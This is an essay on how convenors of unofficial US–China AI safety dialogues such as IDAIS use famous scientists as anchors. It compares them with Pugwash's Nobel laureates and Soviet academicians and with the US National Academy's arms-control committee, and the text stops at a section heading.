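# Eminent scientists as anchors of cross-border AI safety dialogues

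## What convenors want from famous scientists

Since the early Cold War, private groups have brought citizens of rival states together to discuss dangerous technologies, often when their governments were barely talking. The convenor of such a dialogue is the person or organisation that calls it, chooses whom to invite and runs it. Many convenors build the guest list around a few eminent scientists, counting on them to attract other participants and give the meeting authority. A participant who does this is an anchor. The Pugwash Conferences on nuclear weapons, which began in 1957, are the usual model. The leading current example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of Chinese and Western scientists that began in October 2023.

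Suppose a convenor has one seat left at a meeting of American and Chinese AI experts and must choose between a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and an adviser who is almost unknown outside one ministry but whose memos the minister reads. The prize winner would bring the meeting press coverage, while the adviser could put an idea in front of someone with the power to act on it. Convenors of AI safety talks have often chosen the prize winner, though handbooks on unofficial diplomacy mostly favour people like the adviser.

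### Unofficial talks and the problem of transfer

Track I is ordinary diplomacy. In a track II dialogue, citizens of rival states talk unofficially and speak for themselves, not for their governments. A track 1.5 dialogue is also unofficial, but some serving officials take part in a personal capacity. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023) distinguishes the tracks in much the same way, by who takes part, and adds a track III for grassroots meetings. Usage varies, though, and *Conducting Track II Peacemaking* (Burgess and Burgess, 2010), a United States Institute of Peace handbook, applies "track II" to anything that supports official negotiations, whether officials or private citizens do it.

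In the magazine Canadian Government Executive, Peter Jones, a former official who has run unofficial talks between Indians and Pakistanis for years, also distinguishes track II from the backchannel. In a backchannel, governments send people to talk quietly, with instructions. Track II participants may be influential, but they have no instructions and should never act as though they did.

Nobody at a track II meeting can commit a government to anything, so its success depends on transfer, the passage of ideas from an unofficial dialogue into the decisions of governments or companies. Jones thinks transfer is harder than it looks. Officials are wary of ideas from outside the bureaucracy, partly because such ideas complicate their lives and partly because they fear losing control of the issue. Convenors also have little solid measurement to guide them. Fisher and his co-authors reviewed the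 research on dialogues between hostile groups and found some of the evidence dubious and some of it missing. Most advice about whom to invite comes from practitioners' experience.

### Who counts as eminent

The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, gives the Turing Award to individuals. Andrew Yao won it in 2000, and Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 award. It is useful to convenors largely because journalists can explain it in a few words, as "the Nobel Prize of computing".

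An academician is a member of a national academy of sciences or engineering. In the United States, existing members elect new ones, and membership brings no official rank. In China, as in the Soviet Union, the title is also a rank that the state recognises. Officials can infer from it something about how the state regards the holder, but most Western newspaper readers don't know what it means.

Founders of a field may have neither a major prize nor an academician's title. Their standing is highest among researchers, who learned from their papers. One person can have all of these credentials (Yao is both a Turing laureate and a Chinese academician), but a convenor who wants press coverage in London may need a different guest from one who wants to be heard in Beijing.

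### What the name is supposed to bring

The most visible benefit is press attention. Editors recognise a famous name and run a story about a meeting they would otherwise ignore. Officials and company executives, or their staff, read it and learn that experts from both countries have agreed on something. That knowledge might matter more than the wording of the agreement. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers, argues that a public summary of a meeting could help prevent a situation in which American and Chinese developers both skip safety measures because each expects the other to. But it concedes that a summary without names may attract little notice.

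Practitioners of track II diplomacy, however, tend to distrust publicity. George Shultz, US Secretary of State for most of the 1980s, wrote in his foreword to Jones's *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that good track II is often so quiet that few people know of it, while the bad kind becomes notorious.

Famous scientists can also help convenors reach senior officials. A minister's office turns down most requests for meetings but is more reluctant to refuse a laureate. The laureate gets half an hour, brings a colleague who knows the policy detail, and hands over the group's proposal. It is plausible that a laureate can secure such a meeting, but the minister still has to want what the group is offering. The minister may well have agreed to the meeting only to be photographed with the laureate.

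Political cover is the protection from charges of disloyalty or naivety that participants gain when respected or approved people also take part. Burgess and Burgess warn that peacemakers often look like traitors to their own communities, and that many organisers keep their meetings discreet or even secret for this reason. Some participants have also taken legal risks. According to Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015), influential Israelis first met Palestinians in track II settings when Israeli law forbade citizens to meet anyone affiliated with the Palestine Liberation Organization.

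AI safety workshops carry no risk that stark, but Guest and his co-authors expect that some observers would see them as improper dealings with an adversary, and that participants' careers could suffer. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) adds that policymakers may worry that participants will pass on knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or reveal how far their own country has progressed.

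If a laureate or an academician is taking part, a junior researcher can tell a nervous dean so, and anyone who wants to call the trip disloyal has to say the same of a national figure. This works only while that figure is well regarded at home. Guest and colleagues point out that a controversial participant can damage the others' credibility by association. They cite Lyndon Johnson's administration, which avoided dealings with Pugwash for fear that opponents would accuse it of consorting with communist stooges.

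The last benefit is scientific credibility with the other side. American and Chinese researchers read the same papers and use the same methods, so a technical warning from someone who invented one of those methods is hard to dismiss as a foreign government's manoeuvre. Listeners check the warning against what they know, perhaps come to share it, and report it to colleagues at home who would have ignored the same claim from a foreign think tank.

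Pugwash had its own version of this idea, that scientists, as scientists, could set national loyalties aside for a while. Historians cited by Guest and colleagues found that these loyalties never went away, but thought the belief still did some good because it may have helped participants stay on decent terms through the worst periods.

### Two reasons to doubt it

Scientists may simply stand too far from policymaking. Harold Saunders, a former American official who flew on Henry Kissinger's shuttle missions after the 1973 Middle East war and later took up unofficial dialogue, collected the complaints that policymakers make about outsiders. In Saunders, Diamond and colleagues' *Interactive Conflict Resolution* the thoughtful version of the complaint is that people outside government have no authority to negotiate, do not know the issues under negotiation, and can mislead the parties. (A ruder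 version speaks of meddling do-gooders.)

The complaint applies to every unofficial participant, but presumably more to a scientist who has spent forty years on learning algorithms than to a retired ambassador. The scientist may not know which office drafts the relevant rule, or what the other side refused three years ago, so a proposal can be technically right and still useless to the official who receives it. Some scientists have advised governments for decades. A convenor can also fix some of this by pairing the scientist with a policy specialist, but with only one seat left, the convenor has to choose between them.

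The other doubt is about how the public and officials interpret the signatures. These dialogues often end in a short consensus statement that participants sign by name and publish. Readers may treat it like a celebrity endorsement, noticing who signed and skipping the argument. Whether the comparison is unfair depends on the claim. A Turing Award for work on neural networks is decent evidence that the winner can judge what such networks might do, but poor evidence that the winner can judge whether two governments could verify a treaty. Statements on AI risk tend to mix the two sorts of claim.

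A convenor who relies on famous names also invites critics to cite famous names on the other side. Hinton and Bengio have both said publicly that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival, while LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, has dismissed the idea. An official who judges scientists only by their awards will learn very little from this disagreement.

### What the track II handbooks ask for

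Jones writes that track II often enlists people with official connections, frequently retired senior officials. They have credibility with their former colleagues and know how things get done in a ministry, but they no longer have to defend its position. The University of Ottawa's *Dialogue amidst conflict* describes Jones's own Ottawa Dialogue as having about 70 participants, including many who once held power and whose successors still listen to them. The participants pass on their ideas quietly.

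Shultz came to the same view. While in office, he more than once told American diplomats to inform a foreign government that the United States had nothing to do with a track II initiative. After leaving office, he joined such talks and sponsored a meeting of the Ottawa Dialogue, and he concluded that participants must be people who can sway opinion at home. They need not be former officials, but others must be willing to listen when they come back with a new and unwelcome idea.

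Burgess and Burgess say that the useful people are often mid-level leaders, prominent figures in civil society or in religious and ethnic communities who can reach both decision makers above them and large constituencies below. Their criteria for individuals include availability, commitment to peace, interpersonal skills and a reputation for being thoughtful, honest and trustworthy. For organisations, they add good connections to whoever can make changes happen. The handbook does mention prestige, but as a strength that the people running a dialogue might bring to it.

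Herbert Kelman, a Harvard social psychologist, ran confidential workshops for Israelis and Palestinians for about four decades. Kelman (1998) explains in *Interactive Problem Solving* that the ultimate goal was to move the participants' new ideas into political debate and decision-making on both sides. He therefore wanted people who were "politically influential but not bound by an official position", as he said in Nicholasen's *In Conversation with Herbert C. Kelman*. His examples were parliamentarians, party activists, journalists, former officials and "politically engaged academicians" (meaning academics in general, not members of an academy). Foreign ministry officials were unsuitable because anything they said might sound like policy. A professor could qualify through political engagement, but publications were not a criterion.

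Research on contact between hostile groups raises a further difficulty. Fisher and his co-authors list equal social status among participants as one of the conditions under which such contact works best, but an anchor is by design someone of higher status than most of the other participants. A 35-year-old policy analyst may find it hard to tell a founder of the field that the founder's proposal is unworkable, though the meeting may need someone to say so.

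Jones also describes a problem for convenors that track II specialists call the autonomy dilemma. Influential insiders can carry results back into government, but they tend to think alike and stay close to official positions. Independent people think more freely, but officials neither know nor trust them, and so ignore them. Jones offers no solution beyond staying alert to the problem.

The best argument for a famous scientist is probably that fame avoids this dilemma. A laureate with a secure university post owes the government little but is still known to officials. But Jones's officials want people they both know and trust, and a prize only makes a scientist known. A minister may know who Hinton is and still prefer the judgement of an obscure in-house adviser.

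Chinese academicians are in a different position because their rank comes with state recognition. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants in general to have closer government connections than Americans, and warn that this may limit what they can say. If so, in a dialogue with eminent people on both sides, it could be mostly the Americans who have trouble getting its ideas to their government, and mostly the Chinese who have trouble speaking independently of theirs.

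### When governments listen to experts

Haas (1992) offers a theory of how experts who hold no office can influence states. He uses the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who may come from several disciplines but share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. When leaders are uncertain about a complex technical problem, they turn to specialists for advice, and Haas argues that the way the specialists present the problem can shape what leaders take their country's interests to be. In a later encyclopaedia article, Haas (2001) attributes such a community's power mainly to its reputation for impartial expertise, which is especially valuable when an issue is new to decision-makers.

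The most relevant precedent is nuclear arms control. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) credits an American epistemic community with a key role in creating the shared international understanding and practice of arms control. Leaders relied on the experts' theories and models to form their expectations because there had been no nuclear war to learn from. There has been no AI catastrophe to learn from either, and Guest and colleagues cite the nuclear precedent as a reason to hope that networks of AI experts could play a similar role.

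Someone planning a dialogue might have good reason not to rely too heavily on Haas's theory. Its mechanism needs a group that agrees about causes, and laureates who disagree about whether the danger exists are not such a group, however eminent they are. It also needs a reputation for impartiality, which a scientist can lose by campaigning. The evidence is lopsided too. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that research on epistemic communities has looked too narrowly at groups of scientists, mostly in single cases. The definition fits any professional network with authoritative knowledge that bears on policy, so a minister's obscure adviser may belong to one.

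### A guide written for AI safety dialogues

On 31 October 2023, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a guide by Guest, Aird and Heide that applied this older experience to AI. The guide covers only meetings where people from American, Chinese and possibly other institutions discuss catastrophic risks from AI systems that do not do what their makers intend. Most participants have technical backgrounds, and none represent a government.

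Its advice draws on comparable past events, the track II literature (chiefly Jones and the Burgess handbook), and the authors' own knowledge of AI governance. The past events are Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of recombinant DNA, and a series of cross-cultural workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019. The authors acknowledge that their search for past events was not systematic, that the track II handbooks mainly concern violent conflict, and that they themselves had limited experience of AI safety dialogues.

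On whom to invite, the guide adapts the handbooks' criteria. Participants should:

- see realistically how hard the problem is, both technically and politically;
- tend to follow the dialogue's rules and norms;
- have good connections to the groups that the dialogue hopes to influence;
- be ready to look beyond official positions;
- want to solve the problem;
- have good interpersonal skills;
- have a reputation for being thoughtful, honest and trustworthy.

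The guide's list does not include fame. This is weaker evidence against anchors than it seems, because the list derives from manuals for civil wars and ethnic conflicts, where there was seldom a laureate to invite, and nobody tested it on scientists. The guide's advice that participants should understand the limits of each other's influence seems more relevant. If they don't, trust suffers when someone's institution later acts against the views that person expressed. Foreign guests are more likely to overestimate a famous scientist's influence than anyone else's.

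The guide also discusses whether to publish the guest list. Keeping it secret lowers the political risk of attending and prevents one controversial guest from damaging the others' reputations. The names are withheld only from the public because, according to the guide, hiding them from governments is neither possible nor desirable. Publishing the list gives participants credit for working on safety, which may attract them in the first place and give them more influence afterwards. Paul Berg, the main organiser of Asilomar, invited journalists and believed their presence made the resulting recommendations more legitimate.

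The paper does not settle whether to publish participants' names, but it suggests a compromise in which convenors name the people who gain from publicity, leave out those it would hurt, and say openly that the list is partial. This arrangement suits anchors well, because a laureate can appear publicly while a company researcher or a ministry's adviser stays off the list. The laureate's reputation then does not protect the adviser in public, but an adviser who isn't named may not need that protection.

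Fynn Heide, one of the three authors, later co-founded the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), the non-profit organisation that runs IDAIS. According to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), SAIF began in 2023 as a project within FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and has since become independent. Heide now helps to run the best-known series of dialogues built around famous scientists, although the guide does not list fame among its criteria. This need not be a contradiction, since a laureate can also be well connected and constructive, but it is a reason to check IDAIS's practice against the guide's advice.

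Three questions help check what a famous scientist contributed to IDAIS or any other dialogue with an anchor. The first is whether the scientist's name brought access or attention. Evidence would be a particular meeting, invitation or news story, with some reason to think a lesser-known person would not have got it. The second is whether the scientist's involvement protected junior and exposed participants, judged by whether they came, spoke freely and kept their standing at home. The third is whether anything from the dialogue influenced a decision. Evidence would be a rule, a budget, a company policy or a line in an official agreement that someone can trace back to the dialogue, which is much harder to find than a headline.

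## The Pugwash Conferences: Nobel laureates and Soviet academicians

The Pugwash Conferences began with a statement that the philosopher Bertrand Russell read to the press in London on 9 July 1955. Its eleven signatories, nine of them Nobel laureates, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs could end human life, asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully, and called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Albert Einstein had agreed to sign shortly before he died that April, so the text became known as the Russell–Einstein Manifesto.

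### Whose names Russell wanted

Russell chose the signatories to make a political point as well as a scientific one. The historian Geoffrey Roberts recounts this in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, edited by Kraft and Sachse (2020), using letters and Soviet party archives. Russell's main partner was Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French Nobel laureate in chemistry and a communist. He was president of the Soviet-aligned World Peace Council and the World Federation of Scientific Workers, a left-wing association of scientists' organisations.

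Joliot-Curie wanted a large international conference, but Russell expected it to take too long, run into trouble over visas and end in arguments that would leave the public with no clear impression. Russell wrote to Einstein that "a very small number of very eminent men can do much more", at least to begin with. He also told Joliot-Curie that the signatories should represent all shades of opinion, so that nobody could accuse them of leaning towards either side.

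Russell was hard to dismiss as a communist sympathiser because in the late 1940s he had advocated threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear energy. He reportedly told Joliot-Curie that he wanted to work with him precisely because Joliot-Curie was a communist.

The list was less balanced than Russell had hoped. Leopold Infeld, a Polish physicist, was the only signatory from the Soviet bloc. Russell had also invited Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who directed a leading physics institute in Moscow. Skobel'tsyn drafted a reply suggesting that the signatories first meet to agree on a text, and sent it to the party leadership for approval. He never signed the manifesto. At the press conference, Russell could say only that Soviet scientists were sympathetic.

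Russell and Einstein brought the manifesto publicity, but according to Roberts the call for a conference came from Joliot-Curie, whose Federation had been lobbying for one since the early 1950s. Without that call, the manifesto might have been one more appeal that newspapers covered only briefly.

### From eleven signatures to twenty-two guests

Russell soon tired of the conference idea and told the physicist Joseph Rotblat, another signatory, that it was up to scientists to take it further. Most of the work fell to Rotblat, the British laureate Cecil Powell and Eric Burhop, a physicist at University College London who was active in the Federation. Burhop had already struggled to find a sponsor who combined enough eminence, influence and impartiality, though many candidates had one or two of these. The geneticist Hermann Muller, a laureate and signatory, declined to recruit colleagues of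 a "western outlook" because he thought he was too left-wing for the job. The German chemist Otto Hahn predicted that American scientists would assume the conference was a communist venture and stay away.

The organisers planned a small meeting in India for January 1957 and invited some thirty scientists. About twenty had accepted by October. But the organisers needed £8,000, and Rotblat would not accept even £500 from the Federation because he believed any link with it would keep the Americans away. The Suez and Hungarian crises then made travel difficult. That left an offer from Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, to pay for a meeting at his lodge in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia.

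Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash in July 1957. The largest group was American, and others came from Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia, Austria, France, Poland, China and the Soviet Union. Only three of the nine Nobel laureates who signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto attended: Muller, Powell and the Japanese physicist Hideki Yukawa. Russell and Joliot-Curie were too ill to travel. The participants were senior scientists, but most had not won a widely known prize.

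The Soviet delegation included high-ranking officials. Aleksandr Topchiev, who led it, was chief scientific secretary of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Skobel'tsyn also chaired the committee that awarded the Soviet government's peace prizes. Aleksandr Kuzin, a radiation chemist, and Vladimir Pavlichenko came with them.

The organisers also worried about how the British group would look. Burhop had done much of the preparation, but he went to Pugwash as technical support and kept his name off the concluding statement. He later explained that his name next to Powell's would have made British participation appear very left-wing. The Federation received no public credit either, which annoyed him.

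Skobel'tsyn gave Burhop the impression that he had travelled a long way for very little. In Moscow, however, the Academy held a session on the meeting and set up a working group under Topchiev, which became the Soviet Pugwash Committee. In August, *Pravda* printed a statement by 200 prominent Soviet scientists praising the initiative. By December the organisers had a Continuing Committee of Russell, Rotblat, Powell, Skobel'tsyn and Eugene Rabinowitch, an American biophysicist who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The committee decided whom to invite to later conferences, often on personal recommendation.

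### Standing in Moscow and standing in the West

A Soviet participant needed both scientific rank and political approval. The state chose people it considered reliable, briefed them before they left and debriefed them when they returned. Topchiev and Skobel'tsyn belonged to both the scientific and political elites and had direct links to the Kremlin.

Western participants came as individuals. They could criticise their governments, but few had any way of reaching them. Rotblat in Britain and Rabinowitch in the United States were political outsiders who relied on better-connected colleagues. Scientists in a centralised dictatorship had less freedom to dissent but found it easier to reach the people in power. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who has studied Pugwash in the Soviet Union, calls this contrast the "paradox of state strength".

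Western participants therefore could not easily tell whether a Soviet academician was expressing a personal opinion or stating an official position. This may have mattered less than it seems, because official positions were worth hearing and a participant who reported to the Kremlin could also take new arguments back. Kraft and Sachse conclude that the Western leaders of Pugwash understood and valued the arrangement, while watching for attempts at manipulation.

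Fame could also give a scientist some independence from Moscow. In January 1955 Joliot-Curie said at a World Peace Council meeting in Vienna that nuclear war could destroy all human life. Soviet representatives, on urgent instructions, asked him to retract the statement. The official line had just changed, and such warnings now counted as too pessimistic about the survival of socialism. He was ready to resign the Council's presidency rather than retract, and that June he repeated the warning in similar terms at its assembly in Helsinki. Moscow needed him as a figurehead, and a lesser-known French communist probably could not have defied it this way.

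In the West, the Pugwash leaders invited people from both the left and the right, including some with establishment connections where possible. They kept discussions confidential by letting participants use what they heard but not attribute it to anyone, and they set aside small rooms for private conversations. Rotblat and Rabinowitch became close to Topchiev, and such friendships probably helped when relations between the governments were bad.

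### Eaton's money and the charge of disloyalty

Eminence did much less to protect Western participants from political attack. France had dismissed Joliot-Curie as head of its atomic energy commission in 1950, after he declared that communist scientists would never help to make war on the Soviet Union. Britain withdrew Burhop's passport in 1952, just before a planned trip to Moscow. It soon returned the passport, but he needed permission to visit communist countries until 1962. Both men were among the founders of Pugwash, and critics could easily point to their politics, although neither episode concerned Pugwash.

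In the United States, Eaton made the problem worse. He alone funded the first two conferences, and he contributed $10,000 of the roughly $24,000 that American participants raised for travel to the third, in Austria in 1958. His staff typed the papers, recorded the sessions and distributed the proceedings. The organisers held the summer 1959 conference at Baden, near Vienna, without his help, and Rotblat later thought it had suffered from a lack of proper organisation. Weeks later they met in Pugwash again as Eaton's guests.

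Carola Sachse, writing in Kraft and Sachse, describes Eaton as a patron who enjoyed publicity and had strong opinions about foreign policy. He befriended the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, urged Americans to meet the Soviets halfway, and in 1958 compared the FBI and other American agencies to the Gestapo on national television. He also held his own retreats in Pugwash under the same name as the scientists' conferences, and reporters seldom distinguished the two. Rabinowitch complained of press reports that made the scientists look like Eaton's puppets.

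The scientists at the third conference received little press attention in the West, even though they ended it with a public declaration and a large celebration in Vienna. Newspapers in the Soviet Union and China covered it at length, but American reporters gave more attention to Eaton's visit to Khrushchev just beforehand than to the entire conference.

The conflict peaked in 1960. In May, Khrushchev walked away from a summit in Paris after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane. He chatted with the Eatons in front of the press before flying to East Berlin. Eaton accepted the Lenin Peace Prize at Pugwash that July. Senator Thomas Dodd of the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee threatened him with the Logan Act, a 1799 law against private citizens conducting their own diplomacy. In 1961, the subcommittee's staff published a study that treated the Pugwash conferences as a vehicle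 for Soviet propaganda.

By then Rabinowitch and two American colleagues, Harrison Brown and Bentley Glass, had publicly broken with Eaton. In a letter in the autumn of 1960 to the *Bulletin*, which Rabinowitch edited, they said that Eaton had neither started the conferences nor chosen their topics. He could attend future conferences only as a guest and could no longer fund them. The Americans also wanted to drop the name Pugwash, but it was already too well known. In 1962 the organisers settled on the name Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs.

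Pugwash still had trouble raising money after it broke with Eaton. Paul Rubinson, a historian of American scientists and the Cold War, finds in the same volume that suspicions of left-wing sympathies led potential funders to give to less controversial causes. The stigma also persisted in government. The Johnson administration, which took office in November 1963, was reluctant to deal with Pugwash even though people close to the White House had by then been attending for several years.

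Soviet and American scientists therefore had different kinds of political cover. A Soviet scientist could attend safely because the state had approved the trip. An American could point to a Nobel laureate's example, but many American anti-communists regarded the laureates themselves as the problem.

### Tracing an idea: the treaty on missile defences

Pugwash's influence on governments is hard to establish. Many accounts claim that it influenced the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth describes the conferences as a source of new ideas that shaped foreign policy, especially over that treaty and the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. But Allen Pietrobon singles out Norman Cousins as the unofficial go-between in the test-ban talks. Cousins, a magazine editor with no scientific standing, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev from October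 1962 and was useful because both leaders were willing to see him.

The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences is a better test, because it rests on an argument that many people at first found absurd, since defences seem harmless. If one country can shoot down incoming missiles, its rival has a reason to build more of them, and the first country then needs more defences. Both end up spending more without being safer. In a crisis, a country with good defences might also be tempted to strike first, expecting to stop any retaliation.

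The American engineer Jack Ruina and the American physicist Murray Gell-Mann argued against missile defences at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, early in 1964. Ruina had recently directed the Pentagon agency in charge of advanced missile-defence research. Soviet participants were sceptical, but the conversation continued, partly in a smaller Soviet–American study group that had grown out of Pugwash. In June 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made a similar argument to the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, who rejected it. The two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972.

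Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* is the best-known argument that such conversations mattered. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) summarises the book as highlighting Pugwash's part in preparing both the 1972 missile-defence treaty and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Evangelista traces ideas across the Iron Curtain and asks who in the Soviet system had the power to act on them. Bernd Kubbig, who also studied the 1972 treaty, calls the Pugwash scientists "icebreakers".

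The order of events fits this account. Soviet scientists heard an unfamiliar argument, had years to think it over, and were unusually well placed to repeat it to their leaders. Yet Kosygin's refusal came three years after Udaipur, so whatever the academicians had reported by then had not persuaded him. There were also other causes. McNamara had made the argument officially, Soviet engineers were having trouble with their own system around Moscow, and the United States had decided to build its own defences, which gave the Soviet Union something to bargain for. Pugwash probably made the argument familiar to Soviet experts sooner than official talks alone would have. It is much harder to say whether the treaty would have failed, or even come later, without Pugwash.

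### Laureates or advisers?

Neither American who spoke at Udaipur was a Nobel laureate at the time (Gell-Mann won the physics prize in 1969). Ruina's authority on missile defence came largely from having run the research, so a Soviet listener could assume he knew what the Pentagon's engineers had tried and why they doubted it would work.

This fits a wider change in who attended. The early meetings had not reached enough Americans with political influence, and Khrushchev complained that the scientists at Pugwash talked while the American decision-makers and their advisers sat elsewhere. The Moscow conference of late 1960 was a turning point. Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer who had already advised Eisenhower, went to it and within weeks became Kennedy's science adviser. Western governments began to see the conferences as useful and to send people they trusted. Besides Wiesner, the participants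 of these years included Walt Rostow and Henry Kissinger, neither of them a natural scientist, and the British government adviser Solly Zuckerman. John Cockcroft, who had led Britain's nuclear research, had both a Nobel Prize and long government experience, but that was a rare combination. (The national academies later built bilateral arms-control committees around scientists who also advised governments.)

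Washington and London became interested in Pugwash mainly because it gave them access to Soviet scientists with connections to the Kremlin. Roberts credits Joliot-Curie's Federation with getting those scientists to the first meeting. Joliot-Curie had known Skobel'tsyn since they worked together in Marie Curie's laboratory in Paris, around 1930. An eminent scientist therefore did help bring the Soviets to Pugwash, but through an old friendship and left-wing politics at least as much as through his Nobel Prize. His politics would have disqualified him as a messenger to Washington, so people like Wiesner took that role.

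Eminent physicists were divided, too. Edward Teller, a leading designer of the American hydrogen bomb, opposed the test ban that most Pugwash scientists wanted. *Pugwash Scientists* (Sachse, Kraft and Vargha, 2022) notes that the fashionable term "science diplomacy" conveys optimism about scientists as mediators and gives little sense of how much they disagreed with each other.

### What the archives can show

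The discretion that allowed Pugwash participants to speak frankly also left few records of who said what, which makes their influence hard for historians to trace. Pugwash leaders preferred to discuss sensitive matters in person or by telephone, and their committee's minutes are often little more than lists of agenda items. Many government files on nuclear policy also remain classified.

The surviving papers are better evidence that the party leadership controlled the scientists than that the scientists persuaded the leadership. They show, for example, that Skobel'tsyn's draft reply to Russell went to the party leadership and that instructions were sent to Joliot-Curie in Vienna. The best evidence of influence in the other direction would be a returning academician's report containing a new argument, followed by an official paper that adopted it. Even then, a historian would have to rule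 out that the official had heard the same argument from an embassy or an intelligence service, or had thought of it independently.

Kraft and colleagues borrow a distinction between direct influence on policy and indirect influence on the climate of opinion in which governments make it. They think Pugwash arguably had indirect influence and may also have had direct influence. They cite messages from heads of state, acknowledgements by Kissinger and Mikhail Gorbachev, and the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, which Pugwash shared with Rotblat. This is fairly weak evidence. Heads of state send greetings to many conferences, and a peace prize reflects the Nobel committee's opinion. Gorbachev's testimony counts for more, since he led one of the governments that Pugwash hoped to influence, but a politician looking back has reasons to be generous. Some critics have described scientists who campaigned for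 arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy, but the effect of Soviet attempts to steer the debate is as unclear as the effect of Pugwash itself.

Kraft and Sachse go further in their introduction and suggest that historians stop concentrating on narrow influence. They ask whether a friendship formed at a conference counts, or a chance remark that someone later repeats to a minister. They would rather study what Pugwash meant to its participants and how it brought science and politics together, and they suggest its long survival as one sign that it was useful. But organisations can survive for decades on loyalty and habit. Their approach may be a sensible way to write history, but it doesn't much help a convenor who is deciding whether to build a dialogue around a laureate and needs to know whether it is likely to change a decision.

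### Physicists then, AI scientists now

Participants in an IDAIS meeting in Beijing appealed to Cold War scientific cooperation, which took place when scientists and states had unusually close ties. Governments had built the bomb, owned every warhead and employed most of the people who understood the designs. Rotblat and Burhop had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs. Joliot-Curie and Cockcroft had run national research programmes. Even physicists who had left government work often had former colleagues still there.

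Companies build the leading AI systems, but Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao are university professors, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023. Although they helped lay the foundations of their field, engineers at a few firms know far more about how the newest systems behave and what those firms plan to do next. A Turing laureate therefore resembles Einstein in 1955 more than Ruina in 1964, with great authority on the underlying science but no recent experience running the programme in question.

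A professor who is independent of the AI companies and has no shares to protect may be more believable when warning about their products. But persuading officials achieves less than it did in the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union could carry out their agreement to limit missile defences by changing their own military programmes. A government that accepts an AI scientist's warning has to get private companies to comply, and it may be reluctant to try if it is worried about a foreign rival.

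## The national academies' arms-control committees: scientists who also advised governments

In May 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences set up the Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC), chiefly to discuss nuclear weapons with Soviet scientists. Pugwash had found that it needed people like Jerome Wiesner, who could talk to both physicists and presidents. CISAC was largely made up of such people, and Wiesner became a member. In 1988 its sixteen members also included a former chief of staff of the US Air Force and a former director of the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory.

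### Members who had worked for presidents

At least six of the sixteen had belonged to the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Dwight Eisenhower created after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. *Controlled Exchanges*, by the historian Wang (2019), traces the connection between the two committees. Richard Nixon, annoyed that scientists opposed his missile-defence plans, dissolved the presidential committee in 1973. A few former members kept advising Henry Kissinger informally, and several later worked through the Academy.

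One of them was Wolfgang Panofsky, a particle physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project and directed the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. In 1959 he led the American delegation at technical talks in Geneva on detecting nuclear tests in space. Whenever the two sides disagreed, the Soviet scientists thought verification was easier than the Americans did, which suited each government's policy. Panofsky concluded that the attempt to separate the science from the politics had failed. He chaired CISAC until 1993.

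Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, helped turn the hydrogen bomb into a practical weapon in the 1950s. He also advised Kissinger and became CISAC's longest-serving member. He could discuss a weapon's weaknesses with the foreign engineers who might build it, and then with the American officials who might have to respond to it.

Careers like these are a good answer to the complaint that eminent scientists stand too far from policymaking. But the two men learned about government by working for it, and election to an academy would not have taught them the same things. The Academy says CISAC's rotating membership includes distinguished scientists and experts in policy and military affairs, so scientific rank was never the only qualification. A convenor without a generation of former presidential advisers to choose from would find the committee hard to copy.

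### Private talks that both governments knew about

CISAC started just after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and exiled the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had denounced the invasion, to the closed city of Gorky. The American academy suspended joint workshops with its Soviet counterpart from February 1980 until 1985. The academy exempted the planned arms-control talks because it thought them too important to stop, according to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004).

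The Soviet Academy needed the Communist Party's permission to take part. Minutes in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016) show that the secretariat of the party's Central Committee approved preliminary talks on 16 December 1980. The Academy could propose delegates, but the Central Committee had to confirm them and their instructions. The two sides held an exploratory meeting in June 1981 and their first regular one in January 1982. By 2004 they had met 30 times.

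Panofsky later explained the rules to a Chinese audience. The participants issued no communiqués, joint statements or public reports. Private foundations and the Academy's own funds paid for CISAC, and its members told American officials what they planned to discuss and what they had heard. He contrasted CISAC with Pugwash, which also tried to influence public opinion. When someone asked whether CISAC's advice had changed any government decisions, he said he couldn't be certain.

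This secrecy covered only the dialogues. CISAC also published its own studies. Its chair and director, Jeanloz and Harrington (2005), write in *International Security & Arms Control Committee Celebrates 25th Anniversary* that a report on monitoring nuclear weapons drew on the committee's talks with Russia, China and India. Members could therefore use what they had learned from the talks in public without naming the foreign scientists who had taught them.

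### Velikhov's access to Gorbachev

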